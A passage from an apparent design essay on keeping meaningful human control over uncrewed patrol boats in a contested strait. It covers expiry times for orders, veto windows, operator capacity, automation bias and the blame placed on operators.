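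Unarmed systems can use the same scheme. The boats could warn vessels only on an operator's order, warn only vessels they have identified as heading for the lane, or warn every vessel they have not identified as a supply ship. The first setting fits the strait, where operators keep real-time control of warnings.

### Aborting a task and losing the link

An abort criterion ends a task when a measurable condition arises, such as waves above two metres or a person in the water nearby. It must also specify what the boat does next, because a boat that stops across a vessel's path is still an obstacle. The boat also needs a default action for when the link fails. Stopping may block a channel, returning to harbour may take the boat through the fishing fleet, and continuing means acting on old information, so the default should depend on what the boat is doing at the time. The designer must also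 decide how long a silence counts as a lost link, since a boat that abandons its task after every two-second interruption will be of little use.

Part of the order for the strait might look like this, with invented figures.

| Instruction | Form | Fallback if the boat cannot comply or has no link |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the mapped patrol area | Limit on place | If pushed out by current, return by the shortest clear route |
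| Film from at least 150 metres unless an operator orders otherwise | Limit on action | Turn the camera away |
| Warn a vessel only on an operator's order | Control order | Send no warning |
| Shadow the chosen vessel at 300 metres for up to 20 minutes | Play | End the play and return to station |
| If a person is in the water within 50 metres, stop the propeller and alert the commander | If-then | Stay stopped and switch on the lights |
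| If the link fails while blocking, back away through the water just crossed | Default | Stop if that water is no longer clear |
| Withdraw to the waiting area 30 minutes after a person last reviewed the order | Expiry time | Anchor, if the way there is not clear |

### What the planner has to foresee

All of these instructions depend on anticipatory awareness, which Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish from the foresight people use while watching events. An operator who sees a vessel turn can use that foresight to project its course a few minutes ahead. Anticipatory awareness involves imagining situations that have no direct connection with the present, and the person must anticipate every moral risk in the space of possible scenarios. Hardly anyone could meet this standard literally outside a very simple setting, and Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that it becomes nearly impossible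 when the environment is unpredictable.

The drone that was routed around sacred buildings but met a funeral procession shows how such foresight fails. The planner presumably wanted to respect the villagers' religious life, but expressed this as a list of fixed places, which didn't cover mourners walking through the streets.

A planner who hadn't thought of funerals could still have protected the procession by instructing the drone to climb whenever its camera detected more than twenty people together. The same instruction would have covered weddings, markets and football matches. The drone would sometimes climb unnecessarily, which would slightly hinder the search. Broad triggers based on features the machine can detect make up for some of what planners fail to foresee. They don't help when the machine can't detect the relevant feature, such as a family mourning inside a house.

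Designers can also improve the foresight itself. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest simulating courses of action, and Baum and colleagues suggest trying draft instructions on a simulated system before deployment. Local people are another source of foresight. For example, a skipper could mention that the whole fleet leaves harbour together on the first day of the season, which a naval planner might never think to simulate.

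Planners also need to understand the system, because they may foresee a situation correctly and still be wrong about what the machine will do in it. A planner who expects fog may not know that the classifier mistakes wooden boats in fog for debris. One way to check planners' understanding is to have them write down what they expect the machine to do before each simulated run. A wrong prediction reveals a gap in understanding even if the run ends without harm.

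Simulation may not close the gap for some systems. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that users of an opaque system may not know what mistakes it could make, or why, and so may be unable to set limits that guard against them. The planner can then use limits that don't depend on the opaque part. For example, a boat that misreads every vessel it meets can still obey a speed limit and stay out of the fishing grounds.

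### How long instructions remain valid

Predictions become less reliable the further ahead they reach, so instructions need an expiry time. The published example is the Harpy munition, whose two-hour search limit restricts how far ahead its user has to predict. The limit presumably also reflects the munition's fuel capacity, and designers of other systems cannot simply copy the two-hour figure.

A simple calculation can replace the guess. If situations the plan does not cover arise at random for a boat in the strait, at an average rate of one every ten hours, the probability that none arises in t hours is e^(−0.1t). This formula comes from dividing the watch into short intervals, each with the same small chance of such a situation, and multiplying together the chances that nothing happens in each as the intervals shrink. The probability is 95 per cent for half an hour, 82 per cent for two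 hours and 45 per cent for eight. A planner who writes orders for the whole eight-hour watch is therefore more likely than not to have failed to cover a situation that arises.

The planner sets the expiry time by choosing p, the lowest acceptable probability that nothing unforeseen arises, and solving for t, which gives t = −ln(p)/0.1. If p is 95 per cent, the instructions expire after 31 minutes, and if p is 99 per cent, after six. The choice of p is a moral decision and should depend on what the boat may do. A five per cent risk of an unforeseen situation may be tolerable for a boat that only watches from a distance, but not for one that may move into another vessel's path. By the same formula, the Harpy can search for two hours at that level of risk only if unforeseen situations occur on average no more than once in about 39 hours of searching.

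The model assumes that the rate is constant and that one uncovered situation doesn't make another more likely. Neither assumption is quite true at sea, where fishing boats leave harbour together at dawn and a storm produces several emergencies at once. An adversary who studies the team's boats will create the situations they handle worst, making the average rate from past watches of little use. The model also counts harmless and fatal surprises equally, and it describes only one boat. If six boats meet surprises independently, the team's rate is 0.6 an hour, and the chance of no surprises in half an hour falls to 74 per cent.

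The rate of uncovered situations has to be estimated from exercises. Thirty hours of exercises without one show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.1 an hour.

If surprises arise at a constant rate, renewing the order doesn't prevent them, but it limits how long they can go unseen. Sixteen half-hour orders still leave only a 45 per cent chance of an eight-hour watch without a surprise, but a person looks at the situation at least every half hour. If surprises arise mainly because the plan is getting out of date, a proper review also makes them rarer. Suppose the rate is 0.02 an hour just after a review and rises by 0.04 with each hour that passes. The chance of a watch without surprises is then 24 per cent under a single order and 62 per cent if someone revises the order every two hours.

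But reviews take time. Six boats on half-hour orders need twelve reviews an hour, or one every five minutes. At that rate, operators may renew orders without reading them, and the expiry time would then give them only nominal control. The designer may have to set longer expiry times for watching and keep short ones for riskier tasks.

### Carrying out a decision or making a new one

Prior control counts as human control only if the machine carries out the person's decision rather than making its own. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a spectrum that runs from the guided torpedo to the naval mine to the boat that neutralises threats. Experts can place a system on this spectrum by asking what the person's instruction left the machine to decide.

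A person who fires a torpedo chooses the ship, and the torpedo only has to steer. A mine is set to an acoustic signature, which a person chose to pick out a class of ships, and it only compares sounds with that signature. If it sinks a ferry that has the same engines as a warship, the fault lies with the person who chose the signature or the place. But a mine stays active much longer than a torpedo runs, so a decision that was sound on the first day may be one that nobody would make a year later, once ferries have started to cross the area again.

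The boat's instruction differs in kind because "threat" refers to an intention. Sensors measure speed, heading and distance, and something has to determine which measurements amount to a threat. If software learned to do this from examples, the machine interprets the order. A useful test is to give several competent people the instruction and the same sensor data. If they agree on the measurements but disagree about whether the vessel is a threat, the instruction leaves a decision to the machine.

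The planner can take back the decision about what counts as a threat by defining "threat" in advance. It might mean any vessel that approaches a supply ship at more than 25 knots, comes within 500 metres and has ignored two warnings. The boat then only has to check whether a vessel meets those criteria. Yet a skipper with a broken radio who is rushing an injured crewman to harbour could meet them too. If the planner would not want force used against that skipper, the definition is wrong, even if it is precise. Precision only ensures that a person made the decision and that others can criticise it before the boat sails.

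Recognition software doesn't always make moral decisions in this sense. People largely agree on what a fishing boat is, so testers can count how often a classifier mistakes one for a patrol vessel. They can't measure errors in recognising "threats" this way, because there is no agreed set of right answers to check the classifier's output against.

### Deciding before the facts are known

Some critics would reject even a precise definition. They hold that nobody can properly decide to use force before knowing the facts of the case, since the harm to civilians depends on who is there at the time. Article 36's demand for control over individual attacks rests on a similar concern. Van Diggelen and colleagues themselves use a version of this argument against the suggestion that an operator could simply trust a killer drone's manufacturer and certifiers. They write that neither made the moral decision,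 because they were too far from the event and didn't know its specifics.

One reply is that soldiers already commit themselves before they have all the facts. A torpedo runs for minutes after launch, and a Harpy may search for two hours. Crews of the Goalkeeper gun switch on its autonomous mode before the missile appears. If every decision to use force had to wait for the last fact, armed forces would have to give up weapons they have used for decades. Hepworth and colleagues add that a chain of human decisions always precedes the deployment of an autonomous system, so someone is always responsible.

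The point about responsibility may be right, but the facts are still missing. The appeal to practice is also weaker than it looks. The fact that such weapons are in use doesn't show that each use is acceptable, because the missing facts matter more in some cases than in others. In open water, hardly anything the crew could learn about a fast incoming missile would change the decision to shoot it down, but when the target is a radar that the enemy can move, a great deal could change in two hours.

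Before allowing a decision to be made in advance, the planner can list the facts it depends on and ask how likely each is to change before the machine acts, and whether the machine would detect the change. Using the Goalkeeper in open water easily passes this test, but blocking speedboats in the strait fails because the blocking boats can't detect who is aboard the speedboats.

### Machines with a moral model

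The most extreme form of prior control is to give the machine a model of morality and let it find the answers. A surveillance drone, for example, would work out how high to fly over civilians without any rule from a planner. Van Diggelen and colleagues call such machines artificial moral agents, and in 2023 they described the technology as still in its infancy. That description needs some updating, since the best language models in the 2026 teamwork tests by Wu and colleagues resisted most pressure to do something unsafe, although the tests used simulated tasks rather than military operations.

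Supporters can argue that people indirectly control the machine's decisions if all the values in its model come from people. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest that this might be the only feasible kind of prior control for highly capable machines in complex settings. Critics consider it incompatible with meaningful human control because a machine would be making moral decisions. Van Diggelen and colleagues add that a machine that doesn't feel grief, fear or regret may have only a shallow simulation of morality.

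The lack of a definite human decision matters more to a designer than the lack of emotion. Unlike a planner who sets a minimum altitude, a planner who installs a moral model can't state exactly what they decided. They have approved a general tendency, and may not learn what it implies for a funeral procession until the drone encounters one. This is true even if the values come from humans, because most moral conflicts arise between values that everyone involved already shares. Under the TNO definition, the machine makes the decision when it weighs those values.

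Researchers are also looking for a middle way between fixed rules and independent moral judgement. Baum and colleagues propose a "normative agenda", a document that sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, when it must hand back control, and the values it should consider when the rules don't settle a case. They reject a complete rulebook because the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. People inspect what the agent did and revise the agenda for the next run. Engineers can combine training with built-in restrictions and outside monitors to make the agent follow the agenda. Baum and colleagues cite a design by Jahn and colleagues that separates reasoning about norms from pursuing the goal.

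The proposal suits its main example, the AI secretary, whose owner can usually apologise for a badly handled email and correct the agenda. Learning from mistakes is much less acceptable if the first mistake destroys a fishing crew's nets, and unacceptable if it kills someone. Baum and colleagues would hold the person who sets the agenda answerable for the results even if they were not at fault, because they could have taken precautions. This is fair if the planner could change the agenda or refuse to use the agent, but not if the planner was given both with orders to sail.

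Moral models are easier to defend when they only identify morally sensitive situations and leave the decisions to a person, as in the machine Van Diggelen and colleagues describe. A boat could alert a person when it detects what may be a crew in distress. If the link is down, the boat can't alert anyone, so it should switch to the planner's most cautious default. A false alarm then reduces coverage of the lane somewhat, and if the boat misses a real case, its ordinary limits still apply.

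## Designing real-time control

Even with orders written before the watch, people still have to decide whether to warn or block a vessel while the boats are at sea. For each decision, the designer has to choose how closely a person supervises the boats and check that the person has enough time to decide.

*FleetScape* (2026), a paper on controlling drone fleets, divides the situation awareness needed for real-time control into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. For moral decisions, van Diggelen and colleagues use the psychologist James Rest's idea of moral awareness, which includes seeing what actions are possible, whom each would affect, and how those people would regard the effects. An operator may have an accurate picture of a fishing boat's position, course and speed but still decide badly if they never consider how losing a net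 would affect its crew.

### Four forms of supervision

The table lists four forms of supervision, starting with the one that takes the most continuous effort.

| Form | What the person must see | Time the person needs | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operation | The boat's surroundings and its response to each command | Constant attention | The boat gets no new command, so engineers must decide whether it stops or holds its course |
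| Approval before action | The proposed action, the evidence for it and the alternatives | Enough to check the evidence | The boat doesn't act |
| Supervision with a veto | What the boat is about to do and how long is left to stop it | Enough to notice, understand and stop the action | The boat acts |
| Takeover on request | Why the boat needs help, what it was doing and what has changed | Enough to build up a picture of the situation from scratch | The boat falls back on a default |

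Remote operation gives a person the most direct control, but usually of only one machine. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations, notes that US civil rules forbid one person to fly more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. Operators also have to work out which command will produce the movement they want, given the direction the machine is facing. Delay makes this harder, because a boat moving at 12 knots with a two-second video delay travels about 12 metres before the operator sees what it has done. In the strait, remote operation suits short, delicate tasks such as bringing a boat alongside a crew in distress.

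Requiring human approval before the machine acts suits moral decisions in which waiting does little harm, but people may approve without checking. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, observes that oversight fails when people stay in the process but have to work too fast, can't see the underlying data, or belong to an organisation that rewards speed over checking. The approval screen should therefore show the camera picture beside the software's label, and refusing should take no more effort than approving.

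A veto spares operators from confirming every routine action, but the veto window has to be long enough for them to notice the action and understand the situation. Suppose an operator checks several boats in turn, returning to each one every 150 seconds. If a boat opens a 30-second window without sounding an alarm, the operator has a one in five chance of looking at that boat before the window closes. Even with an alarm, the operator needs time to understand the situation. A "hold" button that stops the countdown would help, because an operator can press it before knowing whether the action is wrong.

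Takeover on request requires the least from people until the request comes. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of human–swarm teams in crisis management, proposes questions for designers, including what triggers a shift in autonomy, whether operators can always see, contest and stop it, and what the swarm keeps doing if the link fails. In the strait, a boat should ask for help while it can still hold a safe position, and keep steering until an operator confirms the takeover. Otherwise there may be a period when neither the boat nor the operator is in control.

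### A time budget for the strait

Suppose a speedboat is two nautical miles from the lane and closing at 30 knots. It will arrive in 2/30 of an hour, or 240 seconds. The team's boats may not block it, but a supply ship is in the lane, and the commander may have to decide whether to turn the ship aside through water where fishing crews have their nets out. An escalation decision, which an operator has to refer to the commander, might take this long:

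| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| The alert gets the operator's attention | 10 |
| The operator works out what is happening | 60 |
| The operator consults the commander | 90 |
| The operator sends the order | 20 |
| Total | 180 |

The commander has time for one such decision, with 60 seconds left for the ship to respond. But if the ship turns and the speedboat turns towards it, the commander has to decide again. Two decisions take 360 seconds, 120 seconds more than the speedboat needs to reach the lane.

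The designer can make time for the second decision in several ways. Detecting the speedboat at three miles would provide 360 seconds, enough for both decisions but with no time left for the ship to respond. If the operator could decide without consulting the commander, each decision would take 90 seconds and there would be time for both. The commander could also make both decisions in one conversation, by ordering the ship to turn and saying what it should do if the speedboat follows. The second decision would come only a few minutes earlier, but this is still prior control on a small scale and requires the same foresight.

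Designers should also measure these steps in exercises and plan the time budget around slow cases rather than the average. If the commander is on another call and the consultation takes 150 seconds instead of 90, the first decision alone uses up all 240 seconds. Blocking a fishing boat from a mile away leaves no spare time either, because the decision takes three minutes, the uncrewed boat needs two more to get into position, and the fishing boat arrives in five.

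### How many boats one operator can supervise

The time budget assumes that the operator is free when the alert comes. Whether this is likely depends on how many boats the operator already has to look after. The usual estimate is called fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once. Fan-out and the related idea of neglect time appear in Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, and Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, give an equation for it. The version used here comes from Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, who added waiting time:

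capacity = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a boat can go without attention before its performance drops too far. Interaction time is how long the operator spends on the boat once they turn to it. Waiting time is how long the boat goes without attention it needs because the operator is busy or hasn't noticed.

Suppose a boat on routine watch can go 120 seconds without attention, then needs 20 seconds of the operator's time and waits 10 seconds to get it. The operator's capacity is 120/(20 + 10) + 1 = 5 boats. Each boat takes up 30 seconds of a 150-second cycle, so five boats fill the cycle. Six would need 180 seconds, and the operator would fall further behind on every round. Without the waiting time, the formula would give seven.

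An escalation interrupts this routine for 180 seconds, longer than any boat can go without attention, so an operator working alone will neglect the other boats, however few there are. With two operators and six boats in the strait, one operator can handle the escalation while the other takes the remaining five boats, the estimated limit for one operator. The crew can cope with one escalation at a time, but two at once would leave four boats unattended.

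Cummings and Mitchell intended the formula as an upper limit, not a prediction. It assumes identical vehicles that work independently. The boats in the strait aren't fully independent, because one has to cover for another that leaves its post. The result also depends heavily on waiting time. If the wait in the example rises from 10 to 40 seconds, the capacity falls from five boats to three.

Their experiment shows how much waiting can matter. Twelve participants, nine of them officers or officer trainees, each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. Each participant had one of four levels of decision support and completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13. Operators' failure to notice problems caused an average of 264 seconds of waiting, and queues caused 35. In the busier sessions, including waiting time cut the estimated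 capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the decision support. These percentages are rough because only three people used each level of support. But designers still have good reason to measure how long problems go unnoticed, which a formula with only neglect and interaction time leaves out.

Later studies differ on whether fan-out estimates are too low or too high. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found, through mathematics and simulation, that the largest manageable team is always at least as big as the fan-out estimate. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, concluded from three experiments that the older models are too optimistic, because neglect time mixes what the robot can do with how people choose to divide their attention. Both may be right if ideal scheduling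 allows larger teams than the formula predicts but real operators can't keep to an ideal schedule.

Field exercises run by DARPA put one commander in charge of over 100 air and ground robots, which may make an estimate of five seem far too low. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) concludes that one person can, although the commander's estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold. IEEE Spectrum later reported that the controllers were overloaded only 3 per cent of the time in one particularly hard experiment lasting several days. That would be about 14 minutes of an eight-hour watch, and the overload may well occur when something is going wrong.

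The commanders could manage so many robots because they didn't steer each one. They selected plays and made minor adjustments, according to Oregon State University. Perkins found that this kind of group control makes operators less able to observe and direct individual machines. That may be acceptable when robots map empty buildings. In the strait, an operator has to see whether one particular fishing boat has its nets out, so the figure of 100 is a poor guide to how many boats the operator could supervise there.

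### Whether silence can count as approval

Supervision with a veto lets one person watch more boats, because the boats don't wait for an answer. Van Tuijn and colleagues' pattern for uncrewed boats has a mode called "human-approved execution", in which a boat takes a critical action once a person approves it or a countdown expires. Planners can lock critical tasks to this mode before the mission, so nobody can switch them to autonomous execution. But even with the lock, the boat still acts if nobody answers. Van Tuijn and colleagues list the pattern's status as "Concept", so there is time to correct this.

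Silence can reasonably count as approval in some settings. If a committee chair circulates minutes that will stand unless someone objects by Friday, the members approve them by doing nothing, because they know the deadline, have time to read the minutes and can easily object. An attentive operator with a clear display and enough time is in a similar position. Under the TNO definition, holding back is also a moral decision, so an operator who watches the countdown and lets it run has made a moral decision.

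Waiting for approval can also do harm. Suppose the boats propose 200 actions, of which 180 are right and 20 wrong, and the operator misses one proposal in twenty but judges the rest correctly. If every action needs approval, nine right actions don't happen. If actions go ahead unless the operator vetoes them, one wrong action happens. The veto is better unless a wrong action is more than nine times as harmful as a missed right one, which is probably not the case for moving a camera mast but may well be for driving a boat into a fishing crew's path.

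The case against counting silence as approval is that silence doesn't reveal what the operator was thinking. The operator may have agreed with the action, been busy with another boat, misread the screen or lost the link, and the log will look the same. If the operator never saw the proposal, nobody approved it. The calculation above also assumes that people check proposals equally carefully under both arrangements, which is doubtful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. An uneasy operator may therefore let a countdown run even though they would have refused to press "approve".

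One group in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment had 30 seconds to veto each arming or firing of a weapon. Their estimated capacity still fell by 36 per cent when waiting time was included, mainly because they failed to notice problems. In the same simulation, operators with a veto did best on several measures, but their aircraft mistakenly destroyed friendly targets more often.

A designer can usually decide whether an action may proceed when a veto countdown expires by asking whether the planner would have authorised it with nobody watching. If so, the planner has already approved it through prior control, and the veto window adds protection. If not, the operator's silence doesn't count as approval. Boats may keep clear of each other or back away from a fishing boat when the countdown expires, because the planner would have allowed both anyway, but they may not block a vessel just because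 nobody vetoed it. The screen should label the permitted actions "will proceed unless stopped", and nobody should call them human-approved.

Where a veto is acceptable, the time budget determines the minimum length of the veto window. An operator who decides alone needs 10 seconds to notice, 60 to understand and 20 to act, so the window should last at least 90 seconds. If the operator has to consult the commander, the window should last at least 180 seconds. A 30-second window would give most operators only nominal control.

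### Nominal control and the moral crumple zone

People who have only nominal control may still get the blame when something goes wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the indicator that operators used to infer it was misleading. The operators believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and the presidential commission wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor. Elish objects that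 this explanation leaves out the designers of the control room and the managers who had ignored a recurring fault in the plant's filters, though she doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse.

The 2018 accident she describes is closer to supervision with a takeover. A self-driving Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. The safety driver was supposed to watch the system and take over in an emergency, but video showed her looking down just before the impact. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving.

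Such misplaced blame doesn't follow every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the operators couldn't have known about the malfunction, and that investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the story became public. Her study covers public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability or military discipline. Military rules make commanders accountable, so the operator might not be the only one blamed. But the video from the control room ashore would probably show an operator failing to press a button, and would not show who had chosen a 30-second window.

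The concept should not excuse every operator. An operator who ignored a clear warning, despite having 90 seconds to act and a working stop button, had real control and can fairly take some of the blame. For each veto or takeover, the designer should therefore write down who would get the blame if it went wrong and whether that person could have prevented the harm.

Purchasing rules may not prompt anyone to design for real-time control. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) compared AI for targeting with ordinary flight-planning software. Flight planners mainly have to check that the software calculated a route correctly from known inputs. Users of the targeting AI have to recognise when it is working outside its expected conditions, and they need real authority to override it or switch it off. The study found that the standard documents for the Pentagon's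 software purchases don't clearly include these requirements for targeting AI.

### Evidence on over-reliance

People can have enough time and still follow bad advice. Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine, and algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues tested for both in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

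Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy by looking at the shape of its wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds for each of ten images. In most trials, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier trials with an AI adviser, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public when they counted only trials in which the advice was wrong and adjusted for differences such as age and skill at the task. The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had been well tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when it had not (4.6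 per cent), and whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably overstate aversion. The 236 cadets had five easier trials each, and about 44 per cent of all their trials came with AI advice, which suggests about 519 easier trials with advice. The analysis covers 516 trials, so it seems to include those in which the advice confirmed the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer counts as having rejected correct advice.

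The finding on automation bias is stronger. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public, so they probably began with more right answers that bad advice could have overturned. But the experiment can't show that military training made the difference, because the cadets also knew more about AI and took the survey three years later. They were also students looking at still images, so the result may not hold for officers many hours into a watch.

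The experiment measured only errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice. It could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because no machine prompted them. This is its most important limit for a designer of veto windows, because an operator who lets a wrong action go ahead because no alarm sounded makes an error of omission. The results for cadets are therefore no reason to expect that operators would stop such actions.

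Better software won't necessarily reduce over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator whose classifier has been right 500 times has little reason to check it the next time. Distrust can also be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

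### Evidence on takeover

Taking over from a machine takes time even after the person has noticed the problem. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, operators needed an average of 82 seconds from selecting an aircraft with a problem to sending it a solution. This included the time to get their bearings, which the experimenters couldn't measure separately. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the figure doesn't transfer directly to the strait, but it suggests that a few seconds would be much too little time for a takeover if the problem requires a new plan.

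The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows that even a few minutes may not be enough for people to regain control when automation disconnects. As Elish recounts, ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot and automatic stall protection disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. Pilots learn early in their training to recover from a stall by lowering the nose. But just over a minute after the pilots took over, one was pushing his control stick forward while the other pulled his back, and neither could feel the other's movements. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

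The crew had enough time in principle, since recovery was still possible from above 30,000 feet, but they lacked practice and did not clearly understand what the aircraft was doing. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. When they did lower the nose, the stall warning sometimes came back on, which made the right action seem wrong. This happened because the computer had rejected the extreme readings as invalid and accepted them again only when the aircraft began to recover.

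Aviation's certification rules made this combination of failures easy to miss. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. Testers who applied that rule in the strait would approve a boat that alerted operators 60 seconds before a collision, whether or not anyone could prevent the collision in that time. Testers should instead measure how long an operator who has just been busy with another boat takes to make this one safe.

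### Remedies and their costs

Better displays could help operators notice problems, but even a display that seems helpful can make things worse. *FleetScape* attributes much of the difficulty of supervising drones to separate camera feeds, data panels and flat maps, which operators have to combine in their heads. For the strait, a single map could show every boat, its next action and any open veto window. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, however, one version of the display highlighted future periods of heavy workload and suggested ways to avoid them. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft.

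Small differences in a display's design can affect how well operators perform. *Global vs. local decision support for multiple independent UAV schedule management* (Cummings and Brzezinski, 2010) compared two versions of a scheduling display, one of which took a more global view of the schedule. Operators performed better and had better situation awareness with the more local version, with no significant increase in workload. Designers therefore need to test each version with operators before deployment, which takes time and money.

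Explanations can help operators judge whether to trust a recommendation, but they take time to read. If an explanation adds 10 seconds to each 20-second interaction, the capacity in the strait falls from five boats to four. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that designs worked best when they made people think critically about the advice and check it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. For a warning in the strait, the system could have the operator look at the picture and say whether nets are out before it shows the classifier's result. This takes longer than a pop-up explanation, so it is best kept for moral decisions.

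Assigning fewer boats to each operator leaves more time for each decision but requires more operators, who need training, bunks and relief crews. Too light a load is also risky, because situation awareness also declines when people are bored. An operator with one quiet boat for eight hours may be no better prepared for an emergency than one with five. Shorter shifts and regular practice at steering the boats by hand would help, and the practice would also maintain the skills operators need to take over.

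A team can slow the tempo more often than it seems. It can't slow the speedboat, but it can hold a supply ship outside the strait until the operators have dealt with the last alert. Waiting is risky in war, because the ship may be exposed to attack there. Software can also save time elsewhere. Kahn and colleagues report that the US 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people with only 20. A commander can use such savings to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets.

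The remaining remedy is to make decisions earlier. Before each supply ship enters the strait, the commander could check where the nets are that morning and decide which way the ship should turn if a speedboat comes. The operator would then only have to recognise the situation and give the order, which takes 90 seconds instead of 180. The commander gives up some information by deciding before the speedboat appears, and the instruction needs an expiry time because the nets will move. This is probably a good exchange for a ship that takes half an hour to pass.

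## Dividing authority among several controllers

If the commander decides in the morning which way a supply ship should turn and an operator gives the order that afternoon, they share one decision. The nets may move in between, and each may rely on the other to check. The table of controllers lists everyone who can influence the boats, but not whose order the boats follow or who has to notice such a change.

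A team can divide control by function, area, time or rank, and most teams combine these. The team in the strait divides control by rank. A fleet commander decides whether the boats patrol at all, and a watch commander ashore runs each watch and decides whether to block a vessel. The team also divides control by time, since the planner sets limits before the watch and a fresh crew takes over after eight hours. The two operators could divide control by area, with each taking half the strait, or by function, with one steering all the boats while the other watches all the cameras.

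Information can get lost at every boundary between controllers. If the operators divide the work by function, the camera operator may see nets that the person steering doesn't know about. If they divide it by area, each may think that a vessel on the dividing line is the other's responsibility. After a shift change, the new crew may not know that a skipper has already explained why he can't turn. Decisions that have to go up a rank take longer. The designer can compare options by counting how many recorded decisions would have crossed a boundary under each. Nearly every approach to a vessel needs both steering and a camera, whereas fishing boats with nets out stay in one place for hours, so dividing the strait by area is probably better than dividing the work by function.

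### What the Reaper crew has to know together

The crew of the MQ-9 Reaper divides control mainly by function. The pilot flies the aircraft, the sensor operator works the cameras, the mission coordinator oversees the mission, and the intelligence analyst interprets the pictures. The pilot and sensor operator sit together in a ground control station and talk to the other two remotely.

Such a crew needs distributed situation awareness, an understanding of the situation that a group builds by exchanging information. Van Diggelen and colleagues (2024) treat complete awareness across the group as a condition for shared control.

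Suppose the crew is following a truck that stops beside a building. The sensor operator sees people get out, and the analyst knows from last week's pictures that the building is a school. The mission coordinator knows that a friendly patrol will arrive in ten minutes, and the pilot knows that the aircraft has fuel for another twenty minutes. Together the crew has all these facts, but each one has to reach the decision-maker in time to affect the decision. Knowing that the building is a school doesn't help if the analyst mentions it after the pilot has fired.

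Van Diggelen and colleagues judge that the Reaper's design preserves control because it has trained operators, a shared station, high-resolution video and a reliable satellite link. These are good reasons to expect crew members to share an understanding of the situation, but they don't show what any crew knew when it made a decision.

For each moral decision, the designer can list the necessary facts, who learns each one first, and how it reaches the person deciding. More people can contribute more facts, but they also have more conversations to maintain. Four people form six pairs and eight people form 28, by the formula n(n − 1)/2. A larger crew therefore needs rules about who tells whom.

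### Several people giving instructions in advance

People can also share prior control, an arrangement that van Diggelen and colleagues call pattern 7 in their 2023 chapter. They describe a similar process in ordinary command, where each order is based on newer information and refines an earlier order or redirects the plan.

Each controller adds detail that the one before didn't have. In the strait, the fleet commander might forbid filming fishing crews from closer than 50 metres. The planner, who knows the local crews, sets the normal distance at 150 metres but lets an operator go closer to identify a particular vessel.

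The pattern shows that several people give instructions but not how the instructions combine. Suppose the fleet commander requires at least four boats in the lane at all times, and the planner requires each boat to withdraw 30 minutes after a person last reviewed its order. Each rule is sensible on its own, but if an emergency keeps the operators from reviewing orders for half an hour, the boats can't obey both. Someone has to look for such conflicts before the mission by running the complete set of instructions in a simulation, because neither the commander nor the planner would find this one by rereading their own instructions.

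### Whose order prevails

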